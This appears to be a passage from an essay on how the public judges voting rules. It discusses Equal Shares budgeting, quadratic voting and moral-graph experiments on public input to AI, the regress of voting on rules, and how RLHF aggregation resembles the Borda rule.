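*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) presents Aarau as evidence that Equal Shares increases legitimacy and names Świecie, Assen and Winterthur among the cities that have since used it. Their experience shows that the method is practical, but not why opinions changed in Aarau, where no comparison group voted under the usual method. Aarau had also already used Equal Shares by the time of the second survey, so people may have come to favor it partly because the city had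 used it.

The second survey also took place before most people could have seen the finished projects. By the end of 2024, nine of the 17 were complete, five had been given more time and three could not go ahead. Residents' opinions may have changed again by then.

### Justifying a result to people who dislike it

In experiments with more than 600 people, published in 2022, Sharadhi Suryanarayana, David Sarne and Sarit Kraus studied explanations of particular voting results. Participants learned which candidate had won a vote in which voters ranked the candidates. Some also read a justification, either from other people or generated by a computer from properties that theorists consider desirable.

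Justifications made participants more satisfied with the result and more willing to accept it when the winner was their least preferred candidate. Computer-generated justifications worked about as well as human-written ones and were better at reducing the belief that someone else should have won. This study comes closer to testing losers' consent than the Zurich experiment does, because it focuses on people who disliked the result.

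But a justification can be true and persuasive without showing that the rule is best. In the earlier five-ballot example, supporters of plurality and of the Borda rule could each give a true argument for their winner. If each argument made losers more content, a city could increase acceptance under either rule just by giving the argument for that rule.

A longer description of ranked-choice voting, however, did not make it seem fairer to Anthony and Kimball's American respondents. Unlike the participants in Zurich and in Suryanarayana and colleagues' experiments, they had no result to judge. The Americans had also known plurality voting all their lives, while few of the Zurich students had any experience of participatory budgeting. Either difference could explain why the findings differed.

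People may also be more receptive to an explanation of a rule they helped to create. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes a version of the Method of Equal Shares developed with participants for a residents' committee that funds culture in Winterthur. In 2025, 38 members evaluated 121 proposals and gave 378,901 francs to 43 of them. They could inspect the result the same day, with tables and receipts to help them follow it. A committee this small can show whether such tools are usable, but it can't be used to reliably estimate how much they change opinions.

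### Separating understanding, persuasion and satisfaction

In the Zurich experiment, the explanations probably changed opinions, since the effects differed between randomly assigned groups. It is unclear whether students were responding to a better understanding of the method or to a well-chosen argument for it. In Aarau, satisfaction with the result seems to have mattered more than the final explanation. People had seen a list with ten extra winners, and many liked it without accepting that projects with more votes should lose. But the large increase there also reflects, in unknown proportions, earlier persuasion, differences between the questions and the fact that Equal Shares had become the city's method.

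A better study would use the same questions before and after the vote and randomly assign people to receive different information. The following comparisons would help separate the possible causes.

| Possible cause | Useful comparison |
|---|---|
| Understanding | People who read a neutral explanation and people who read none, with a test in which they work out the winners of a new example |
| Persuasion | People who read arguments from supporters of the rule and people who read arguments from its opponents |
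| Satisfaction with the result | People asked just before the winners are announced and people asked just after |
| Preference for what exists | People told that the city already uses one method and people told that it uses the other |
| Liking through use | Towns assigned at random to different methods, over several votes |

If opinions change because people understand the rule better, they should change most among those who can apply it to the new example, whoever wins. If persuasion is responsible, supporters' and opponents' arguments should move opinion in opposite directions, even when people learn equally little about the count from either side.

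The effect of using a rule would be the hardest to measure. In a single vote, people experience the rule and its winners together, so researchers would need several votes in which different groups win and lose. They would also need to follow up with people who drop out, because those who remain after several rounds will probably be the ones who liked the rule from the start.

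## How participants judge the counting of public input to AI

An AI company that asks the public how its chatbot should behave needs a voting rule, or an equivalent method, to turn many people's answers into instructions for one system. Some researchers testing such methods have asked participants what they thought of them. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, also randomly assigned people to different voting rules, including quadratic voting.

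### Paying more for each extra vote

Under quadratic voting, *n* votes for one option cost *n* squared credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. The tenth vote alone costs 19 credits, which gives people a reason to spread their votes across several options. Someone with 100 credits can cast ten votes for a single option or five for each of four.

Under weighted voting, the other method in the experiment, each credit counts as one vote. Suppose three people with 100 credits each are deciding how a chatbot should describe political videos.

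| Option | Person 1 spends | Person 2 spends | Person 3 spends | Weighted votes | Quadratic votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyze emotions | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Give more facts | 0 | 36 | 36 | 72 | 12 |
| Build in user feedback | 0 | 64 | 0 | 64 | 8 |
| Keep the current model | 0 | 0 | 64 | 64 | 8 |

The option of analyzing emotions wins under weighted voting because one person spent all their credits on it. Under quadratic voting, giving more facts wins because two people supported it, even though they spent fewer credits in total. Quadratic voting gives strong preferences more influence than one person, one vote does, but less than weighted voting does.

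Sharma and colleagues also varied how many credits people had. In half of the groups, everyone had the same number. In the other half, 20% of participants held 80% of the credits, to imitate the influence of a technology's early adopters. In an unequal group of 30 people sharing 3,000 credits, six people would have 400 each and the other 24 would have 25 each.

When everyone spends all their credits on one option, weighted voting gives each of the six participants with 400 credits 16 times as many votes as an ordinary participant with 25. Quadratic voting gives them four times as many, because 400 credits buy 20 votes and 25 credits buy five. The six cast 80% of all votes under weighted voting and half under quadratic voting.

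### What voters thought of four rules

The 114 participants were Americans who already used generative AI tools, and each received $30. They looked at GPT-4's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it with a chatbot and with one another, and then voted on how to improve such descriptions. The options were the four in the example above.

| Voting method | Credits | People | Average satisfaction (1–5) | Average share of credits for more facts | Average share for emotions |
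|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Equal | 29 | 3.89 | 43% | 26% |
| Quadratic | Unequal | 30 | 4.17 | 33% | 31% |
| Weighted | Equal | 27 | 3.96 | 39% | 29% |
| Weighted | Unequal | 28 | 3.93 | 40% | 24% |

Participants were fairly satisfied under every rule. Those who used quadratic voting with unequal credits were the most satisfied, but the differences are too small to rank the rules. The largest gap between averages was 0.28 points. If answers varied by about a point around each average, as they often do on such scales, chance alone could easily produce a gap of half a point between groups of this size.

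The privileged participants may also have raised the average in the most satisfied group. Six of its 30 members presumably had extra credits, and if that made each of them one point more satisfied, the group's average would rise by 0.2 points. Sharma and colleagues do not give separate figures for people with many credits and people with few.

Equal credits made participants rate political equality about 0.8 points higher (p < 0.001). This is the study's clearest result about a rule, although the two questions were an odd way to measure the rule's effect, because neither mentioned credits or votes. One asked whether participants agreed that "Wealthy individuals do not have more political influence than ordinary citizens", and the other was about the rights and influence of ethnic and religious groups. Participants could still have had the experiment in mind, since the questions came in a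 survey about the voting process.

People may notice that a rule is unequal and still be satisfied with it. Across both voting methods, average satisfaction was 4.05 with unequal credits and 3.92 with equal ones. The stakes were low, and participants might have objected more if the early adopters had been deciding something that affected their lives.

Sharma and colleagues also report that quadratic voting and equal credits each reduced concern about unexpected outcomes. A rough calculation from their regression results suggests that having only one of these features made little difference, while the group with both scored about 0.9 points better on this measure than the group with weighted voting and unequal credits. Yet the group with both features also had the lowest average satisfaction.

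These results need some caution because the questionnaire had 31 statements about the voting process and the quality of its democracy. Testing the effects of the voting method and the distribution of credits on every statement would take 62 tests, and about three would be statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The separate effects on concern about unexpected outcomes (p = 0.013 for quadratic voting and 0.038 for equal credits) could be among them. The effect on political equality is much harder to explain by chance.

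Sharma and colleagues write that voting methods significantly influenced outcomes. But in all four groups, the average participant spent the most on facts and the second most on emotions. These averages don't reveal the official winners, because they don't account for differences in how many credits people had. They suggest, though, that people wanted much the same thing under each rule, and therefore that few participants saw a rule defeat an option most of them supported. Sharma and colleagues also say that quadratic voting gave marginalized people more influence than one person, one vote would have, but no group used the latter.

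The written comments help explain why some people liked quadratic voting. One participant was glad that it counted the square root of a person's credits, which limited the advantage of people who had more. Others liked being able to express how strongly they felt. Republicans and independents raised concerns about complexity, outside influence and whether developers would be open about what they did with the result. Some participants doubted that the developers would carry out the decision at all, and they could not check this as easily as voters in a city budget can check whether a playground gets built.

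### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue against using popularity to decide how a chatbot should respond to a moral dilemma, because it favors commonplace values over wise ones. With support from an OpenAI program on democratic input to AI, they tried another method with 500 people who resembled the American population in age, sex and politics. The method produces a "moral graph", a network of values with links pointing from less wise values to wiser ones.

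1. A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI system should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what the participant would pay attention to when answering, and turns the reply into a short description of a value.
2. Software merges descriptions that express the same value.
3. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser.
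4. If a majority agree that one value is wiser than another in a particular kind of situation, the graph gets a link between them.
5. PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders developed to rank web pages, then ranks the values.

The final graph had 85 values and 100 links. PageRank ranks a value higher when people judge it wiser than other highly ranked values, so its winner can differ from that of a simple vote count. If 12 people judge value B wiser than value A, and five judge value C wiser than B, a simple count puts B ahead of C by 12 to five. PageRank puts C first because B's score counts toward C's.

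The method of counting also affected how values ranked in the experiment. In the 60 interviews where participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the value they expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy". As more judgments came in, this value rose toward the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as evidence that their method recognizes experience. Someone who believes every participant's opinion should count equally might prefer the direct count.

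Some judgments also formed a small cycle, like the majority cycles in pairwise voting. Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the links in that cycle. They suggest either settling such cases by another method, such as voting, or training different AI models for people with different values.

### What 89% of participants agreed with

After the graph was complete, Klingefjord and colleagues showed each participant their own value next to one that other participants considered wiser and one they considered less wise. They asked whether the participant's value had ended up in a fair position, and 89% agreed. In a separate check on the merging of similar values, 95% felt that the merged version represented them well.

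Later descriptions of the 89% are broader than the question participants answered. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 89% found both the process and the output fair, even if their own value did not win. An appendix to the original paper says that 89% of people whose value ranked lower endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. But someone can think their value is in a fair position without agreeing that its neighbor is wiser. Participants also judged the position of only one value among three, so their answers can't show that they considered the whole network of 85 values fair.

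The stories may have made people more willing to accept the result. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted participants to judge whether a new value clarified or balanced an old one, so they had GPT-4 write stories that made each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A fairer test would include stories in which people move between the same two values in reverse. If participants called both changes wise, the links would depend more on the writing than on the values.

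For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two consultations, each with 300 people, on Polis, a website where participants write short statements and vote on one another's. One consultation asked the abortion question. The other repeated the exercise from Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which the AI company Anthropic used Polis to turn public suggestions into principles for training a chatbot. Anthropic's method favored statements with broad support among people who otherwise disagreed.

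The moral graph process scored higher than both consultations on every question about legitimacy, including whether participants trusted the process and whether their contributions expressed what they cared about. But its participants had also had a personal conversation with a chatbot, while those on Polis had written and voted on statements. The difference in scores could therefore come from that conversation rather than from how the answers were combined.

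Participants judged only one ranking, so the 89% who were content with their value's position might have been just as content with a simple count. A better comparison would keep the interviews the same and randomly assign participants to see the same values ranked either by PageRank or by direct votes.

### Losing a vote that never took place

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence about interviews from an experiment on losers' consent with 181 Americans. Participants voted on three workplace policy proposals, including one to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. The proposals did not concern AI behavior, but AI helped collect and present participants' opinions. After each vote, participants read that the majority had decided against them. The researchers had invented these results so that everyone would lose.

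About half of the participants first spent up to 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half could explore a map of other people's views before learning the result. The map placed each person according to how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. These participants could read excerpts from people's interviews and hear the recordings. They had to open three profiles with different views, and on average they opened four and listened for six minutes.

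The table shows the effect of seeing the map, measured in standard deviations, which describe how much answers normally vary. The last column is the sum of the published effect for people without an interview and the estimated difference the interview made.

| Outcome | People who had no interview | People who had an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Understood how the group reached its decisions | 0.77 | 0.45 |
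| Trusted the process | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Were willing to comply | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Felt heard | 0.29 | 0.09 |

Seeing other people's views and experiences clearly increased trust among those who had not had an interview. It increased their willingness to comply by about half as much, and that effect was much less certain, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. One statement about compliance, that people would still follow decisions they disagreed with, was especially close to losers' consent. The map raised agreement with it by only 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant.

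The map increased trust much less among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested in the process and so reacted more negatively to losing.

The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on trust (0.19) or willingness to comply (0.11). Procedural justice theory would predict a larger benefit from being heard. The result also supports the suspicion that interviews explain part of the moral graph's advantage over Polis, at least when participants were asked whether the process captured what they cared about.

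Every participant read that the majority had decided, so the experiment measures the effect of seeing other people's views, not of majority rule. Some participants did give opinions of the rule in follow-up interviews. One person considered the result fair because the majority wanted it. Another said that majority support was not a reason, and wanted to know whether the policy would be good for business. Several people who had not seen the map wanted to know who had voted which way, and one of them suspected the vote was rigged.

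That suspicion was partly right. To make the map match the invented result, the researchers chose profiles whose average predicted support agreed with it, so supporters of a higher minimum wage saw mostly people who opposed it. One participant doubted that the percentages were real but was reassured by hearing their own recording. The recordings were genuine, even though the researchers had invented the majority. Showing people who voted and why can therefore build trust in a false result as well as a true one, unless those people can check the count.

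### Elections inside an AI system

The map relied on predicted support, and its predictions matched the direction of people's actual votes 82% of the time. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, runs a whole election on predicted votes. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of a small group first write down their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model then drafts perhaps 32 statements that might express common ground, and another predicts how each member would rank them.

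The system then combines these predicted rankings, for example with the Schulze method. Unlike ranked-choice voting, this rule always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. It also picks a winner when majorities form a cycle. Group members criticize the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to draft new statements, then holds another election. In the original experiment, participants also ranked some of the statements themselves.

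Participants endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and their groups were less divided afterward. Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed more to these results than any other part of the system. The choice of voting rule may therefore affect how much people like the resulting statement, even if they know nothing about the rule.

But people who endorse a statement may still object to how the system chose it. The first round of statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave minorities more than proportional weight. Someone in the majority might object on learning this. Tessler and colleagues point out that designers could deliberately choose a rule that amplifies minority views. To learn whether participants would consider that fair, researchers could show a group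 the statements that two rules select from the same 32 drafts, explain how each rule works, and ask which rule the group should use next time.

Participants might also object to letting a model vote for them. Fulay and colleagues gave people a button to dispute a model's prediction of their opinion. Many of those interviewed afterward were comfortable with AI collecting and summarizing views but did not want it to make the final decision, especially when the stakes were high.

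## Whether public acceptance should outweigh the theorists' criteria

Even if most participants in a consultation preferred one voting rule to another, the organizers would still have to decide whether to use it. Gaertner and Schokkaert (2012), in *Empirical Social Choice*, argue that nobody can apply a theory of justice in the real world without evidence of what people think. But in their chapter on method, they distinguish what attitudes people hold from which arguments about justice are valid. Surveys can show what attitudes people hold, but organizers would still need an argument for basing the choice of a voting rule on those attitudes.

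### The argument for deference

The argument for using whichever rule the public prefers has three premises:

1. No voting rule satisfies every reasonable criterion, so theory alone cannot settle which one to use.
2. People who have to live with a rule have a claim to choose it.
3. People do not obey decisions made under a rule they reject.

The first premise follows from Arrow's theorem and from theorists' disagreement about which criterion to give up. Something other than the criteria therefore has to settle the choice, but that could be a vote among experts, an act of parliament or a lottery among defensible rules instead of public acceptance. The premise also doesn't make all rules equally good, since Arrow's theorem is no reason to accept a rule that ignores half the ballots.

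The argument therefore depends mostly on its second premise. Ambuehl and Bernheim call it "arguable" that policymakers in representative democracies ought to defer to citizens' judgments about how to combine preferences. If policymakers should defer, the public's liking for compromise is a reason to adopt rules that produce it.

Dietrich (2005), in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, calls a similar premise Procedural Autonomy. It holds that a group's own judgments about procedures should determine how its members' views are turned into a decision. Under this premise, a group that wants a monarchy should get one, whatever theorists recommend. Dietrich treats the premise as an assumption but lists several arguments for it. Choosing a procedure involves moral commitments, which outsiders perhaps should not impose. The "will of the people" could include their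 will about procedures. Members may also know things that a theorist doesn't, such as how much the candidates differ and how harmful a bad choice would be.

The third premise is practical. Dietrich points out that a procedure needs some support, or people will not submit their views or respect the result. He also concedes that many societies use procedures that few people strongly favor, without becoming unstable. The premise is therefore a good reason to avoid rules that many people would refuse to take part in, but a poor reason to choose the most popular rule over one that people merely tolerate.

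### What the public's preference might reflect

Procedural Autonomy concerns judgments about which procedure is right. Dietrich distinguishes these from liking a procedure because it serves one's interests. Someone may think the Borda rule is right while knowing that their favorite candidate has a better chance under plurality. Most surveys record only which rule people prefer. That preference can reflect habit, and it can change with their party's fortunes, as it did among Reform UK's voters. Dietrich accepts that people might be unwilling to form disinterested judgments about procedures, or to reveal them when another procedure would help their side.

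Organizers can also manufacture acceptance. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, real recordings of other people's views increased trust in a result the researchers had invented. If acceptance were enough to justify a rule, organizers could make the rule more justified by publicizing it better.

A majority may also prefer a rule because it harms a minority. In the earlier example of a permanent 60–40 split, deferring to the larger group would give it the rule that keeps it in control.

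Kazeev and Phan (2026), writing about the values of AI systems in *Position*, argue that a norm's quality is distinct from the legitimacy of the process that produced it, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They propose that developers train for competence within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever the public prefers. A comparable minimum standard for voting rules might require that every ballot count equally. Kazeev and Phan defend their limits on the grounds that each has an external benchmark, such as the facts for accuracy. Equal treatment of voters has no such benchmark, so it needs a moral defense.

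Asking people about axioms instead of rules raises the problem of inconsistency mentioned earlier, and a group can endorse incompatible axioms even if each member's views are consistent. For example, three committee members might agree that their procedure must work for any rankings and respect unanimous preferences, but disagree about three of Arrow's other conditions.

| Member | No cycles | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | No dictator | A procedure that fits |
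|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | The chair decides |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | Borda rule |
| Third | No | Yes | Yes | Pairwise majority voting |
| Majority of members | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

Each condition has two votes out of three, and Arrow's theorem rules out satisfying all of them when there are three or more options.

Public opinion is still relevant despite these problems. *Public Opinion and Political Philosophy* (Swift, 1999) examines the tensions between philosophers' analysis of distributive justice and research into popular beliefs about it. Philosophers want to know whether a belief is justified, which surveys of popular opinion don't establish. But philosophers also test their principles against judgments about particular cases and revise whichever seems less secure, a method known as reflective equilibrium. The public can contribute such judgments. Someone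 who says that A should win in the earlier five-ballot example doesn't need to understand an axiom and has no theory to defend. If most people disagree with the result a criterion requires in a simple case, theorists have a reason to reconsider the criterion, though not necessarily to abandon it.

### Voting on how to vote

Even if the public's judgments about voting rules are sincere, well informed and consistent, people will still disagree, and combining their judgments requires a voting rule. If a survey finds that 40% prefer plurality, 35% approval voting and 25% the Borda rule, adopting plurality because it has the most support is itself a use of plurality. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this problem in 1962. A group could vote on which rule to use for choosing a rule, but it would need another rule for that vote, and so on without end.

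A vote on the rules might at least show which one people want, but the answer can depend on how they count it. Diss, Louichi and colleagues (2012), in *On the stability of a scoring rules set under the IAC hypothesis*, give an example with 11 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 3 | B, C, A |
| 2 | B, A, C |
| 2 | C, A, B |

Three scoring rules elect three different options:

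| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (points) | 12 | 10 | 11 | A |
| Plurality (first places) | 4 | 5 | 2 | B |
| Antiplurality (last places, fewest wins) | 3 | 6 | 2 | C |

Suppose the 11 voters choose among the three rules, knowing these results and caring only about who wins. The four who rank A first, C second and B last will rank the Borda rule first, antiplurality second and plurality last. The others also rank the rules by their winners, so the ballots about rules repeat the pattern of the ballots about options. The Borda rule wins with 12 points if the group counts these ballots by the Borda rule, and plurality wins with five votes if it counts them by plurality, so supporters of either rule can truthfully say that the group voted for it.

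The result also depends on which rules voters can choose from. Without antiplurality, six voters prefer the Borda rule, because it elects A, and five prefer plurality. With only two options, both rules select the one with more supporters, so a plurality vote would now replace plurality with the Borda rule. In the earlier five-ballot example, the three C supporters prefer plurality, so even a Borda count would replace the Borda rule with plurality.

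Sometimes every available rule loses when it is used to choose among the rules. Diss and colleagues describe 41 voters for whom the Borda rule and plurality both elect A, while antiplurality elects C. Because 21 of them prefer C to A, antiplurality wins if the voters choose among the three rules by Borda or plurality. But the other 20 voters rank antiplurality last, and the 21 are indifferent between Borda and plurality. If those 21 divide their last places equally, Borda and plurality get 10.5 each, so antiplurality loses under an antiplurality count because it has the most last places, with 20.

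*Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray, 2000) proves that, among rules that treat all options alike and elect any option that everyone ranks first, only dictatorships choose themselves over every rival whatever the voters' rankings. A dictator always gets their favorite option and so has no reason to want another rule. *Self-selective social choice functions*, a follow-up, describes a rule that fails to choose itself as inconsistent by its own rationale. But if dictatorship passes this consistency test and every democratic rule fails it, the test is a bad guide to legitimacy.

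### Rules that would stay in place

In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) set a less demanding test for yes-or-no decisions. They call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative has enough support to replace it under the existing rule. In their model, voters judge a rule by how often they expect it to give them the result they want.

Even majority rule can lose majority support. Suppose a group of five decides by simple majority. Two reformers each support 90% of proposed changes, and three cautious members each support 10%. When exactly three people support a change, they are nearly always the two reformers and one cautious member. Each cautious member therefore loses about two-thirds of these close votes and would do better if a change needed four votes. The three of them have enough votes to raise the threshold to four. Afterward, only the two reformers would want to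 lower it again, and they would need four votes to do so.

A separate rule for amendments can prevent this. If the group decides ordinary questions by three votes but needs four to change the threshold, the cautious members can't raise it. Barberà and Jackson prove that every society has a self-stable arrangement with a separate amendment rule, while some societies have no self-stable single rule for both purposes. Making the threshold for amendments lower than the one for ordinary decisions can cause problems. In California, a school bond used to need two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4% of voters lowered it to 55%, a share too small to pass a school bond under either threshold.

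Barberà and Jackson say explicitly that they are identifying constitutions that can last, not the best ones. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, shows that this distinction matters, because a rule can last either because everyone accepts it or because the people who object cannot change it. Barberà and Jackson consider only rules that count everyone's vote equally, while Gafni also allows rules that give some people more power. In one version of Gafni's model, each person is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, and people who are indifferent between two rules may vote for change. Under those assumptions, only a dictatorship is sure to survive.

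A statistical standard is another way to stop the regress. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, start with a list of acceptable rules. They divide the voters at random into two groups, apply each rule to both groups, and measure how much the two rankings differ. Their method selects the rule with the smallest average difference over all such divisions. The idea is that a good rule would give a similar ranking if the organizers repeated the vote with other voters.

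Choosing a voting rule by its consistency doesn't require anyone to vote on rules, but it still depends on earlier judgments. A rule that ignored the ballots and always gave the same ranking would be perfectly consistent, so Berker and colleagues admit only rules that treat all voters and all options alike. Someone also has to decide that consistency is the right criterion. Consistency is more relevant when a few people represent a larger population, as reviewers and AI annotators do, than when the whole electorate can vote.

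Dietrich proposes a way to decide without choosing a single rule. Each person names the procedure they think is right, and the group adopts the option that the most people's procedures would elect. Suppose five of the 11 voters above favor plurality, three favor the Borda rule and three favor ranked-choice voting. Plurality is the most popular rule, and it elects B. The Borda rule elects A, as does ranked-choice voting, which eliminates C and transfers two ballots to A. Six people therefore favor procedures that elect A, so A wins.

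The group can thus reach a decision that most members' principles support, even though no rule has a majority. Dietrich acknowledges that people could easily manipulate the method. If all 11 members named a rule that elects their favorite option, A would have four supporters, B five and C two, so B would win, as it would under plurality.

### Giving acceptance a limited role

The regress rules out treating public opinion as a complete answer, but opinion can still count for something. Suppose a developer wants the public to choose how its chatbot should respond when users ask for its opinion on abortion. Participants will choose from ten draft policies, some of which are near-copies of one another. The developer first surveys participants about four voting rules, then explains the rules, lets people try them, and asks again. These figures are invented:

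| Rule | Find it acceptable at first | Prefer it at first | Prefer it after explanation and use | A near-copy can change which policy wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 75% | 45% | 20% | Yes |
| Ranked-choice | 65% | 20% | 40% | No |
| Approval | 55% | 25% | 30% | No |
| Borda | 50% | 10% | 10% | Yes |

The last column assumes that participants treat nearly identical options alike, ranking them next to each other or approving both. If the developer followed people's first opinions, it would use plurality.

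One alternative is to treat acceptance as a minimum threshold. If at least 60% must find a rule acceptable, plurality and ranked-choice voting qualify, and the theorists' criteria can be used to choose between them. Those criteria favor ranked-choice voting because near-identical candidates matter here. This approach gives weight to the practical argument for deference without assuming that the most popular rule is best. But the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. At 55%, approval voting would also qualify, and the theorists would have to choose between two rules with different faults. A threshold also favors familiar rules, since people may reject a new one before they get used to it.

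Public acceptance could instead be a tie-breaker after theorists remove the rules unsuitable for the task. That would leave ranked-choice and approval voting, and people's first opinions would favor approval voting by 25% to 20%. This would protect minorities better, provided the theorists consider their interests. But experts could veto the public's most popular choice, and they might disagree about which rules to remove. A theorist who cares most about avoiding last choices would object to removing the Borda rule because of near-copies, since the developer could delete those from the list.

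The third possibility is to count people's opinions only after they have had the rules explained to them and used them, which in this example favors ranked-choice voting. This answers the objection that people are merely endorsing what they know. But the organizers write the explanation, and the Zurich experiment suggests that the facts they choose affect which rule looks fair. People also can't use a rule until someone has adopted it without their considered approval. The developer could adopt a rule for two consultations and let it lapse unless participants vote to renew it. They would then judge it from experience, and it would not stay in place merely because nobody had organized a campaign to remove it.

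### Legitimacy from reasons

Patty and Penn (2014), in *Social Choice and Legitimacy*, base legitimacy on justification instead of popularity. They begin with gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to disadvantage a party. In 2004, the US Supreme Court justices all agreed that severe gerrymanders are incompatible with democratic principles, but they could not agree on a standard for identifying them. A map that is best by one reasonable standard, such as compact districts, can be worse by another. Patty and Penn consider such conflicts normal in politics and argue that a government has to explain the trade-off it made. Their question is about normative legitimacy, or why citizens *should* obey a decision.

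According to Nou's summary of the theory in *The Possible Dream*, a legitimate decision comes with a justification based on its guiding principle and the available alternatives. Each step must be consistent with that principle, and the justification must explain why some alternatives were left out. Patty and Penn show that such justifications always exist, though not for every possible choice.

The chatbot's developer could explain that it chose ranked-choice voting because a rewording should not change which policy wins, and that it rejected approval voting because too few participants found it acceptable. The requirement does exclude some choices, since using the Borda rule after giving the first reason would be inconsistent with that principle. But a developer whose principle was to avoid policies many people rank last might defend the Borda rule just as openly. The theory offers no guidance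 on which principle to adopt.

Reasons have an advantage over an approval rating, even one of 80%, because people can check the reasons. Someone who dislikes the result can ask whether the drafts really included near-copies and whether the developer applied its principle consistently.

### How public input to AI differs from an election

Election law defines who can vote, but the claim that people should choose the rules they live under doesn't identify an electorate for a chatbot. A chatbot may have users in dozens of countries, and its answers can affect people who never use it. Kazeev and Phan argue that in practice "aggregate preference" means the preferences of whichever people the developer had the budget to sample. If 1,000 Americans accept a voting rule, that doesn't show that users in India would accept it. A developer could weight the sample to resemble a larger population, but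 would first have to decide which one.

People's opinions also affect chatbots through training, not only through public consultations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare pairs of responses, and software learns from their choices to score new ones. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently flexible scoring model, the usual version of this method ranks responses exactly as the Borda rule would. If developers first replace each set of conflicting judgments with the majority's choice, the method instead resembles the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many one-to-one majority votes they win. A developer can therefore change the voting rule while preparing data, without anyone voting on the change or noticing it.

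Consultations also differ from elections in that organizers or AI models usually write the options, whereas candidates decide to stand. Suppose three people prefer policy A to policy B and two prefer B to A. A wins under the Borda rule by three points to two. Then the organizers add a reworded version of B, which everyone ranks just below the original. A now has six points, B has seven and the reworded version has two, so B wins although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues point out that AI models easily produce many versions of the same answer. Public acceptance of the counting rule does not prevent organizers from changing the winner by adding a paraphrase.

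A winning candidate normally has a legal right to take office, but a developer can usually ignore a consultation or interpret its result loosely, as some participants in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues suspected. The argument that people won't obey decisions made under a rule they reject is therefore weaker here, because the developer is the one that has to comply. The developer also has a reason to seek approval for its own sake, since a popular consultation can improve its reputation even if the result changes nothing. Before asking whether people accept the voting rule, a developer could publish the rule, say who wrote the options, and commit to following the result, apart from exceptions listed in advance. Participants would then be judging a procedure that could affect the decision.
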